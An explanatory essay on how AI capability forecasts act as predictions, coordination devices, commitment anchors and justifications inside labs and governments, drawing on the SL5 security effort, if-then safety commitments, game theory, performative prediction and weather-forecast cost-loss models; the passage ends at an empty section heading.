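# What AI capability forecasts do inside labs and governments besides predict

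## Forecasts, thresholds and the jobs a forecast can do

An AI capability forecast is a statement, with or without probabilities, of what AI systems will be able to do by some date or at some scale of training. AI companies and governments make, commission and quote these forecasts mainly to find out what is coming. They also use them to give many parties a common date to plan by, to fix the size or timing of a promise, and to explain a decision in public. A forecast can be useful for these purposes even when it turns out wrong, but it can also do harm if people plan around a date that nobody had good grounds for.

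A timeline is a forecast of when a named level of AI capability will arrive. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### A two-year security project

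Suppose a lab has to decide this year whether to begin a two-year project to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model can do) from a major state's intelligence service. The project requires shielded buildings, a network with no outside connection, and chips with security features that current products only partly provide. Two years is the project's lead time, which is how long a safeguard or policy takes to put in place once work begins.

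The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together lab security staff, datacentre operators and government specialists, wants labs to have the option of "Security Level 5" by 2028 or 2029. The label comes from a 2024 report in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would require immediate investment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, describes the attacker as equivalent to a thousand experts with years to work and up to a billion dollars to spend. It concentrates on measures with long lead times because keeping the option open for 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now".

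A timeline first matters to this decision as a prediction. Thiergart and colleagues see such protection as mainly useful to a lab close to fully automating AI research, since other states would badly want to steal or sabotage its model. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI may be one or two years from building its own next generation. If the capability arrives in year T and the project takes L years, work must begin by T − L. For a two-year project, a lab that expects the capability in 2028 must begin by 2026, while one that expects it in 2040 can wait until 2038. Moving the forecast from 2040 to 2060 would not change what the lab does this year.

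A very short timeline can be a reason to put less effort into a project that may not finish in time. Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) included an exploratory project on security against what the company calls the world's best-resourced attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were "a feasible path forward inside the next 1-2 years", the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the target for the exploratory phase from May to September and moved effort to broader security improvements. By October it had a prototype and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

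No lab can finish such a project alone. Chipmakers settle a design years before they sell the chip, so a lab that wants new security features has to ask for them while the design can still change. A chipmaker, in turn, has little reason to add features that no customer has said it will want. A date can prompt both to act by serving as a coordination device, a public signal that lets several parties match their plans whether or not it is accurate. The task force has also limited how much depends on the date. It wants labs to be able to switch on the full level of security within six months of choosing to, so they can prepare by the date and decide about adoption later.

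A forecast becomes a commitment anchor when a lab uses it to set the date, size or content of a promise, such as an announced completion date. Anthropic does something like this in its roadmap. The company thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, and it expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by then. It publishes the goals partly as a "forcing function", a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

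Finally, the lab may publicly give the forecast as its reason for the project. The forecast is then a justification, whether or not it caused the decision. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page introducing the group, opens by noting that many people predict an advance toward AGI within one to three years, and goes from there to the need for security. The page doesn't show whether the prediction led anyone to start the work. There were other reasons to start it. In *Security*, a talk on the same project, Thiergart (2025) mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

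### Promises that start with "if"

Labs set out much of this planning in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

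Thresholds are well suited to if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Much of the appeal is that people can support a commitment without agreeing on when the dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can look forward to strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

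The date still matters because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard isn't ready when a model crosses the threshold, the developer must hold the model back or stop work on it. In Karnofsky's illustration, a company expects the capability in N years and must staff its safeguard teams to be ready by then. The promise is worded the same for any N, but if N is shorter than the time needed to build the safeguards, the company can keep it only by pausing, rather than by steady work. Governments also want to know N. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan ahead.

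### Where the dates come from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews several ways forecasters arrive at N. They had language models draft most of the text and then checked it. The oldest method is the expert survey, in which researchers ask AI specialists for the year by which some capability has an even chance of existing, or for its probability by a set year. The answers change with the wording of the question, and knowing how AI works is a different skill from forecasting it.

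Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of many participants and score them once a question is settled. Prediction markets do much the same through trading. Because "AGI" is too vague to settle a question, organisers replace it with a list of concrete tests. Those tests are usually easier to pass than AGI is to build, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

Other forecasters start from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity as a reference point and projected when AI developers would have comparable resources. Tom Davidson's model of 2023 added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over a growing share of AI research and so speed up later progress. Modellers who work this way have to state their assumptions, which readers can then dispute. But estimates of the brain's capacity differ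 by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the estimate can move the forecast date by decades.

Trend extrapolation needs less theory. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, defining length as the time a human professional would need, and extrapolates the trend. The method fails if the trend changes. Scenarios, such as AI 2027 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describe one possible path in detail so that planners can see what they would have to respond to. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to treat all AGI forecasts more like scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

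Some people also treat company spending as an implicit forecast. It is a weak check on explicit forecasts, because the firms that invest the most often have the most aggressive timelines.

### What the date is a date of

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay for AI may be much shorter.

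Wording alone can produce a gap this large. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the time deployment takes in one place and to how the question was framed in another. Both probably contribute, and a government that quoted either year without stating the question would mislead people.

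Which date matters depends on the decision. For the security project, it is the date the capability first exists, since a thief can take a model before its developer releases it. A ministry planning retraining for displaced workers can watch the labour market and has longer to react. Parties can also use the same date to mean different things. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to "most economically valuable work", while some forecasters use a stricter standard, requiring AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. If a lab and a chipmaker each used a different one of these definitions, both could plan for AGI in 2030 and still have timelines that are years apart. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

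### Telling the uses apart

The forecast "we expect automated researchers by 2028" can serve as a prediction, a coordination device, an anchor and a justification, often all at once. A use matters to a given decision if removing that use alone would change the decision.

- Would it change if the number changed? Move the timeline from 2028 to 2045 and leave everything else alone. If the lab would still begin this year, it isn't relying on the forecast as a prediction. The change has to be large enough to matter, because a shift from 2028 to 2029 might leave the plan untouched even at a lab that takes timelines very seriously.
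- Would it change if others did not know the number? Let the lab keep its own belief, but suppose the chipmakers and datacentre builders had never heard it. If the lab would then shrink or drop the project, the forecast was a coordination device.
- Would it change if the lab could revise its promise freely? If not, the promise binds nobody, and it hardly matters what forecast it was anchored to. Real promises fall in between. In its scaling policy Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade itself, so missing one costs the company some embarrassment and an explanation.
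- Would it change if nobody had to give a reason? Managers sometimes pick the option they can defend to a board or a regulator. If they would choose differently in private, the need for a justification shaped the decision. If they would choose the same, the forecast may still be a justification, but only in the sense of a reason attached to a choice they had already made.

In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that AGI might be less than two years away and that the security work needed to happen in one to two years, yet described the task force's mission as giving labs the option within three. A deadline taken straight from the forecast would have fallen in 2027, but the group is now working towards 2028 or 2029. Most likely, the forecast explains why the group is hurrying, but the date depends more on what builders and suppliers could manage.

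The answers can also depend on one another. A chipmaker may join in only because it finds 2028 believable. If so, the date would no longer coordinate anyone once people stopped believing the prediction.

### What evidence can settle

All four questions depend on what would have happened otherwise, and a lab's decision can't be rerun to find out. Experiments come closest. If researchers randomly assign people to see either a short timeline or a long one, a difference in the groups' responses is an effect of the forecast. But the people tested may respond quite differently from a company's board or a minister.

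Safety frameworks, codes and laws record how their writers said they would use a forecast. They are most useful as evidence of promises, since they often set out what a company must do to change course. Evidence of motives has to come from insiders. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), for instance, reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the company's higher thresholds within two years. This account is valuable, but it is the recollection of someone who had pushed for the policy change he was defending.

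A lab's actions are harder to fake than its written statements. A lab that spends money or gives up a product launch because of a timeline probably believes it. But labs also buy computing power because they fear falling behind a competitor, and the purchase alone doesn't show which reason applied. A track record measures only how well a forecaster predicts, and a forecaster can be wrong for years and still have given an industry a date that helped it.

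Historical cases are useful because their outcomes are known, but people tend to remember the forecasts that worked. Gordon Moore said that his law about the progress of computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every chip company believed that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Such a forecast comes true partly because people act on it. Speeches, hearings and consultation papers, by contrast, preserve failed arguments as well as successful ones. They are good evidence of which justifications officials and companies thought would persuade people, but only rarely of anything else.

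## Theory: how a published forecast changes what people do

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton's main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but like any bank it can't pay back all its depositors at once. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank, which would otherwise have survived for years, has failed.

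Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false. That is too narrow for AI, because nobody can check whether a forecast date for AGI was false on the day someone published it. It makes more sense to use the term whether or not the forecast was based on good grounds.

Merton also warned that a prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error". Most of the essay is about racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so they often did take strikebreaking work. Merton could infer that exclusion caused the strikebreaking because some unions later admitted Black workers, and Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in those industries. We can't make a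 similar comparison for AGI timelines, because there is no second AI industry in which everyone expected AGI to arrive later.

A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a frightening epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures, which reduce the spread of the disease and make the forecast look wrong in hindsight. Forecasters often hope for this result. A doctor who predicts an illness usually wants to prevent it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer the outcome.

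A forecast of an AI capability can be correct even if the harm expected from that capability never happens. Suppose a lab predicts that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and so builds strong safeguards. If the model has the predicted capability but no attack follows, the lack of an attack doesn't show that the lab's forecast was wrong.

### Meeting on the same date

Each depositor in Merton's bank has a good reason to run only if enough others will. The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to communicate, and many picked Grand Central Station at noon. Noon stands out, and people expect others to notice that too, even though eleven o'clock would work just as well. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. A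 widely quoted year for AGI could become a focal point even among people who doubt the forecast.

A simple game shows how a published forecast could change behaviour. Two developers each decide whether to prepare costly safeguards. If both do, each gains 2, perhaps because suppliers will then build the parts and customers will accept the delay. A developer that prepares alone loses 1, and one that doesn't prepare gets 0.

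| One developer's payoff | The other prepares | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | −1 |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that each developer assigns to the other preparing. The expected payoff from preparing is then 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is greater than 1/3. If each developer puts p at 1/4, the expected payoff is −0.25 and neither prepares. A respected body then publishes 2028 as the year by which safeguards should be ready, and each developer raises p to 1/2. The expected payoff rises to 0.5, so both prepare, without either having to change its estimate of when AGI will arrive.

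The announcement has to be public because a public statement addresses all of the developers' doubts about each other at once. If the same body sent each developer a private memo, neither would know that the other had read it, and p might not change. Each developer also has to believe that the other is confident enough, which depends on what the other believes about the first, and so on.

How much a published date can change behavior depends on the payoffs. Suppose an actor gains b if it prepares and others do too, and loses c if it prepares alone. Preparing is then worthwhile when p, the probability that the others prepare, exceeds c/(b + c). With b at 2, raising c from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 1/3 to 2/3, and few announcements would inspire that much confidence. Cutting c to 0.25 lowers it to 1/9. The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare the option of strong security now and leave its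 adoption for later can be read as a way to reduce c.

The game also assumes that each developer would rather prepare if the other does. Suppose instead that a developer could gain 3 by skipping safeguards while its rival was busy with them, because it would win the rival's customers. Skipping would then bring 3p on average and preparing 3p − 1, so skipping would be better at every value of p. A shared date alone would not help in this case, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a law or a penalty, would. Any argument for using timelines to coordinate safety work probably depends mainly on which of the two games real labs face.

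### How the same date can feed a race

The first table also describes two AI developers if "do not prepare" means putting everything into reaching AGI first. Suppose both are preparing, and each puts the probability p that the other will continue at 1/2. Then a prominent forecaster announces that AGI will arrive in 2028 and that whoever builds it will have a lasting lead. Each developer suspects that the other will now drop its safeguards and hurry. If p falls to 1/4, the expected payoff from preparing falls from +0.5 to −0.25, so both race and get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would have got if both had kept preparing.

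The year and the payoffs are the same as before. The only difference is what each developer thinks the other will do after hearing the date. A developer that considers the forecast nonsense will still race if it thinks its rival believes the forecast.

Merton described a similar process in which two governments come to believe war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps cause it. Labs in an AI race could likewise treat each other's haste as evidence that AGI is close, even though that haste was partly a response to the forecast of AGI.

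There are two good objections to this argument. First, a lab may be racing for ordinary commercial reasons, and so would have raced without any forecast. Second, a short timeline can also make safeguards seem more valuable. If developers valued the gain from preparing together at 5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 1/6, and both would keep preparing even if p were 1/4. So the theory shows that a forecast can contribute to a race, but not that short timelines generally do. A date published with a task attached, such as "safeguards ready by 2028", is probably less risky than a bare date for AGI, because it gives rivals something besides speed to expect of each other.

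### Promises that turn into tasks

In the game, both developers already know their options. Sociologists of technology have studied an earlier stage, when a promise about a technology gives people their tasks. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels, and used the worldwide race for high-definition television as one of his cases. He and Arie Rip later described such promises as structures that people fill in by acting. When someone says that a technology will be able to do X and others accept it, they soon start asking who will build the parts, write the standards and pay for it. An organisation that ignores its role then has to explain why.

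This approach grew into its own field, which Borup, Brown and colleagues discussed in a 2006 editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael had stressed in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown its practical value but investors have to keep paying. Much of the spending on AGI happens under these conditions.

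If people accept a forecast that AI will automate AI research by 2028, a security team has a reason to ask for shielded buildings, an evaluator needs tests for automated research, and a ministry may feel that it ought to have an office for the subject. Because the forecast creates this work without anyone assigning it, it is more powerful than a focal point, which only helps people choose among options they already have. But the work may not be worth doing, and a wrong forecast can create a lot of it. The theory is also better at explaining promises that caught on than at predicting which ones will.

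### When the forecast changes its own target

Social scientists long argued about whether a forecast can be accurate if the public reacts to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still match it. Their proofs used fixed points, values that a process leaves unchanged.

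*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in a general form. Let θ be a forecasting rule, and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes once people act on its forecasts. The performative risk of θ is its average error on outcomes drawn from D(θ). A rule is performatively stable if no other rule would have had a smaller average error on the outcomes that the first rule produced, so the forecaster sees no reason to revise it. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each rule measured on the outcomes it would itself produce.

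A linear example makes this easier to follow. Each January a forecaster predicts how much AI will improve that year, on some agreed scale. Investors put in more money when the forecast is higher, so that

outcome = 2 + 0.5 × forecast.

The forecaster starts with 2, sees an outcome of 3, and publishes 3 the next year. Repeating this gives forecasts of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, with the gap to 4 halving each year. The forecasts settle at 4 because a forecast of 4 produces an outcome of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

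A forecast can also be self-defeating. Suppose regulators slow development when the forecast is high, so that outcome = 6 − 0.5 × forecast. The forecasts then swing above and below 4, but they also settle there.

| Year | Self-fulfilling: forecast | Self-fulfilling: outcome | Self-defeating: forecast | Self-defeating: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
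| 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 4.25 | 3.875 |

Someone who looked at the record ten years later would see that the forecaster said 4 every January and was right every December. They couldn't tell from this whether the forecasts were speeding AI up, slowing it down or having no effect, or how much AI would have improved without any forecast. The first equation gives 2 for a forecast of zero, but publishing a forecast of zero could frighten investors in a way that publishing nothing wouldn't. Accuracy also doesn't make 4 a good result. If safeguards can keep up with an improvement of only 3 a year, everyone would be better off if AI improved more slowly.

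The early years are more informative. When the first forecaster raised the forecast from 2 to 3, the outcome rose by 0.5, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. This works only if nothing else changed, and in AI a lot changes from year to year.

A forecast may never settle, even if the forecaster keeps revising it to match the last outcome. If the outcome is 8 minus the forecast, a forecaster who starts at 2 will alternate between 2 and 6 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated revision converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. In a linear example like this one, with squared error, the coefficient on the forecast must be between −1 and 1. They also give a case with no stable forecast, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half and 1 if it is lower. The best forecast in that case is one-half, which is always off by one-half.

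When outcomes involve chance, a stable forecast can also fail to be optimal. In another of their examples, the forecaster predicts the flip of a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should say 83%, even though heads will then come up only about 77% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the average error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best for the forecaster's score, which may have little to do with what is good for anyone else.

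*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes settings in which methods that search for a stable forecast find the one with the highest performative risk. Perdomo later proved that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react, but that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, in the case with no stable forecast, a forecaster could publish numbers just above and just below one-half at random. Half the outcomes would be 1, so the forecasts would be right on average but nearly useless.

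The linear example has one stable forecast, but the coordination game has two. The forecasts "both developers will prepare" and "neither will prepare" can each come true if the developers believe it, just as a forecast that a bank will fail or survive can. A forecaster with that much influence can't use accuracy to choose between the two, and is in effect choosing what will happen.

### Forecasting one's own conduct

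The forecasters discussed so far have been outsiders, but many of the best-known AI forecasts come from companies describing what they are going to build. Central banks have more experience than most with making public statements about their own future actions. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero. It could not cut much further, so it tried to influence the economy by talking about future rates, a practice known as forward guidance. In December 2008 its rate-setting committee said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time", and by January 2012 it had given a date, "late 2014".

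Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, pointed out that "late 2014" could be read in two ways. It could be a forecast that the economy would be weak until then and that the committee would respond as it normally does, which they called Delphic guidance, after the Greek oracle. Or it could be a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. They called this Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Businesses may invest less if they hear a forecast of lasting hard times, but more if they hear a promise that credit will stay cheap through the recovery.

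In the standard economic model, an unexpected signal from the Fed of higher future interest rates should make forecasters expect more unemployment and less inflation. Campbell and colleagues found the reverse for 1994 to 2007. Professional forecasters apparently concluded that the Fed had good news about the economy, so they were treating its statements at least partly as Delphic.

An Odyssean promise helps when people hear it, but by the time the Fed has to keep it, the benefit has passed and only the drawbacks remain. Nothing forces a central bank to keep its promise, so it must rely on its reputation. One of the economists, Charles Evans, had also proposed replacing the date with conditions, so that the Fed would keep rates at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. An if-then commitment about AI safeguards has the same structure. The Fed's actual record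 was mixed. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) concluded that a simple policy rule would have worked better in the first years after the crisis, but that Odyssean guidance seemed to help from late 2011, after the Fed began naming dates.

An AI developer that says "we expect automated researchers by 2028" mixes forecast and commitment more thoroughly than the Fed did. The statement is partly Delphic, meaning a forecast, because the company has seen unreleased models and internal results that outsiders haven't. But the company also decides how much computing power to buy and which projects to staff, so the statement reveals its plans. Employees, investors and suppliers may take it as a promise and organise their own work around it, which would give the company a new reason to keep to the date.

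An AI developer controls its budget but not whether its research succeeds, whereas a central bank controls its interest rate. When a developer misses a forecast date, outsiders can't easily tell whether an experiment failed or the plan changed. The developer may also benefit from being believed, because a confident timeline can help attract capital and staff. Developers would make their forecasts more useful by giving the probability under current plans, specifying which parts they commit to delivering, and naming the events that would change those plans.

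The problem with Odyssean promises also applies to safeguards. A company's promise to pause at some future capability reassures governments and the public today. When the capability arrives, the company has already had that benefit, and pausing would set it back, perhaps with a competitor close behind. The sooner a company expects the capability, the sooner it expects to have to decide whether to keep its promise.

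### How large the effects are

None of this theory establishes the size, or even the direction, of the effect for AI. Sarma and colleagues describe effects in both directions. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but they also signal urgency to regulators, whose response could alter development in unintended ways. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or encourage complacency. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters and labs share social circles and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, and several similar timelines may contain less independent information than they seem to.

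The effect of the feedback depends heavily on the size of the coefficient. In the linear example with a baseline of 2, a coefficient of 0.05 gives a stable forecast of about 2.1, which is close enough to the baseline to ignore the feedback. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 4, and 0.9 gives 20. Nobody knows which coefficient is closest for AI, and the answer probably differs between a lab's hiring, a chipmaker's designs and a parliament's timetable.

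The effect of a published forecast on behavior is hard to estimate because forecasts and progress have common causes. A striking new model leads people to shorten their timelines and investors to spend more, so shorter timelines and higher spending would appear together even if no investor had ever read a forecast. Economists who study the Fed can look at how interest-rate futures prices move on the day of a statement. Prediction markets allow something similar for AI, but a price change there would show only that traders had revised their beliefs, not that a lab had built anything sooner or prepared a safeguard earlier.

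## Theory: when an inaccurate forecast still improves a decision

### Accuracy and value

A forecaster in a desert who says "no rain" every day will almost always be right, but the forecasts will help hardly anyone make a better decision. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people can mean when they call a weather forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and what later happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

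Murphy pointed out that a forecast can improve on one measure of quality without becoming more valuable, and that consistency affects both quality and value. Consistency is the hardest of the three to observe. Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess it for the forecasts they studied, and outsiders have the same trouble with a lab's published timeline because they rarely learn what its staff believe in private. Nobody can score the quality of an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or a predicted date passes, but we can work out how accurate the forecast would have to be to help someone.

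### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists often measure a forecast's value with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. For example, a road authority has to decide each night whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms, and ice on untreated roads causes a loss L. The authority's cost-loss ratio is a = C/L.

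Now suppose that a lab's models may gain a dangerous capability within its planning period. This would cause $100 million of damage unless the lab had safeguards ready, and the safeguards cost $30 million, so a is 0.3. Three more numbers matter:

- s, the base rate, is the chance that the capability arrives within the period.
- H, the hit rate, is the share of arrivals that the forecaster predicts.
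- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of non-arrivals for which the forecaster wrongly predicts an arrival.

All expenses here are fractions of L. Without a forecast, the lab can either always build the safeguards, which costs a, or never build them, which costs s on average. It picks the cheaper option, so its average expense is min(a, s). With a perfect forecast, it would build them only when it needed them and spend sa on average.

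With a real forecast, the lab pays a after a correct warning, which has probability Hs, and after a false alarm, which has probability F(1 − s). It loses 1 when the forecaster misses an arrival, which has probability (1 − H)s. Its average expense is therefore Hsa + F(1 − s)a + (1 − H)s. The value V of the forecast is the saving it brings divided by the saving that a perfect forecast would bring:

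V = [min(a, s) − F(1 − s)a + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A value of 0 means the lab does no better than it would without a forecast, and a negative value means following the forecast makes the lab worse off.

Let s = 0.3, H = 0.6 and F = 0.3. Without a forecast, the lab's average cost is $30 million. This forecaster lowers it to $23.7 million, and a perfect one would lower it to $9 million. The forecaster saves $6.3 million of a possible $21 million, so V is 0.3. Yet this forecaster is right only 67% of the time, while someone who always said "it won't arrive" would be right 70% of the time and save the lab nothing.

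The same forecaster is worth different amounts to labs whose safeguards cost more or less:

| Cost-loss ratio a | Average expense without forecast ($m) | Average expense following forecast ($m) | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 15.9 | −0.84 |
| 0.20 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 31.5 | −0.10 |

The forecast's value V is highest when a equals s. Substituting a = s into the formula gives a numerator of s(1 − s)(H − F) and a denominator of s(1 − s), so V = H − F. The forecast makes the most difference at this point because, without it, the lab has no reason to prefer building to not building.

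The forecast has positive value only if the lab's cost-loss ratio, *a*, is between about 0.20 and 0.46. A lab should act when the chance that the capability arrives exceeds this ratio. That chance is 0.18/0.39, or 46%, after a warning and 0.12/0.61, or 20%, after a "no". Outside the range, the forecast doesn't change what the lab should do, because a lab with a lower ratio should build the safeguards even after a "no", and a lab with a higher ratio shouldn't build them even after a warning.

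Real weather forecasts show much the same pattern. Richardson studied the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' predictions of rain five days ahead. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. For very heavy rain, which fell on only 2% of occasions, the centre's probability forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06. That score compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always states the base rate, and 0 means no improvement. Users with the right (very low) ratio could still get around 60% of the value of perfect forecasts, even though the forecasts had almost no skill by this measure.

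Low cost-loss ratios also seem common. Richardson cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads. If AI safeguards cost this little relative to the harm they prevent, labs should build many of them without waiting for a more accurate timeline forecast.

### Why probabilities serve more people than dates

A yes-or-no forecast depends on someone's choice of how likely an event must be before the forecast is "yes". A choice that suits one user may harm another. The lab with a ratio of 0.10 in the table loses money by following the forecaster. It would have avoided this loss if the forecaster had published the probabilities, 46% and 20%. Both are above 10%, so the lab would have built the safeguards either way and been no worse off than without a forecast.

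Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* gives a real example from the EPS, the European weather centre's system for making probability forecasts. A user whose protection cost a tenth of the loss it would prevent got 40% of the value of a perfect temperature forecast by acting whenever the probability reached 10%, but got no value by waiting for 50%. Some aid agencies already use this kind of rule, releasing money when the forecast probability of a disaster passes a set level. Readers can't apply such a rule to a lab's announcement of "AGI by 2028", because they can't tell whether it means a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

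Probabilities don't help when the party that pays for a precaution isn't the one that suffers the loss. Suppose safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, of which the lab would bear a tenth. For society, the ratio of cost to loss is 0.05, so the lab should always build them. For the lab, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5, so it would rather not build them even after a warning. Neither answer depends on the forecast, and changing the lab's decision would take a law or liability for the damage.

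### Noise, bias and overconfidence

How much harm an error does depends on whether users can see and correct it. If noise replaces a third of the forecaster's predictions with random ones that warn equally often, H falls to 0.53 and F rises to 0.33. The highest possible value drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and the useful range narrows to between 0.23 and 0.41. The forecast then helps fewer people, but it still helps some.

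A forecast's bias may do no harm if readers know about it. If a forecaster always names a date four years too early, readers can add four years. Richardson notes that users can correct probabilities in the same way, reading 80% as 50% if events given an 80% chance happen half the time. Methods that score forecasts by hit rates and false alarms ignore such miscalibration, so a badly calibrated forecaster can score as well as a well-calibrated one. Glahn (2004) considered this a major deficiency. These methods measure what a forecast is worth to someone who knows the bias, but they can badly overstate its worth to someone who takes the numbers at face value. For AGI, the only guide to the bias is forecasters' records on shorter-term questions, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on those may not carry over to longer-term ones.

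Overconfidence mostly hurts labs whose ratios are so low or so high that they should ignore the forecast. Suppose our forecaster says 90% instead of 46%, and 5% instead of 20%. A lab with a ratio of 0.10 should always build safeguards, but it skips them when the forecast is 5%, which raises its average expense from $10 million to $15.9 million. A lab with a ratio of 0.60 should never build them, but it does when the forecast is 90%, which raises its average expense from $30 million to $35.4 million. Labs with ratios between 0.20 and 0.46 make the same choices as before.

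Strategic bias, where forecasters say something other than what they believe because they gain from it, is harder to correct. In Murphy's terms it is a failure of consistency. If our forecaster profits from excitement about AI and randomly turns half of its "no" forecasts into "yes", the chance of arrival after a "yes" falls from 46% to 35%, barely above the base rate, but after a "no" it is still 20%. Readers can therefore discount what the forecaster wants them to believe and pay more attention when it says the opposite. But incentives change. A lab may prefer short timelines when raising money and longer ones when a legislature is considering a strict law, so a correction that worked last year may fail this year.

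### What the simple model leaves out

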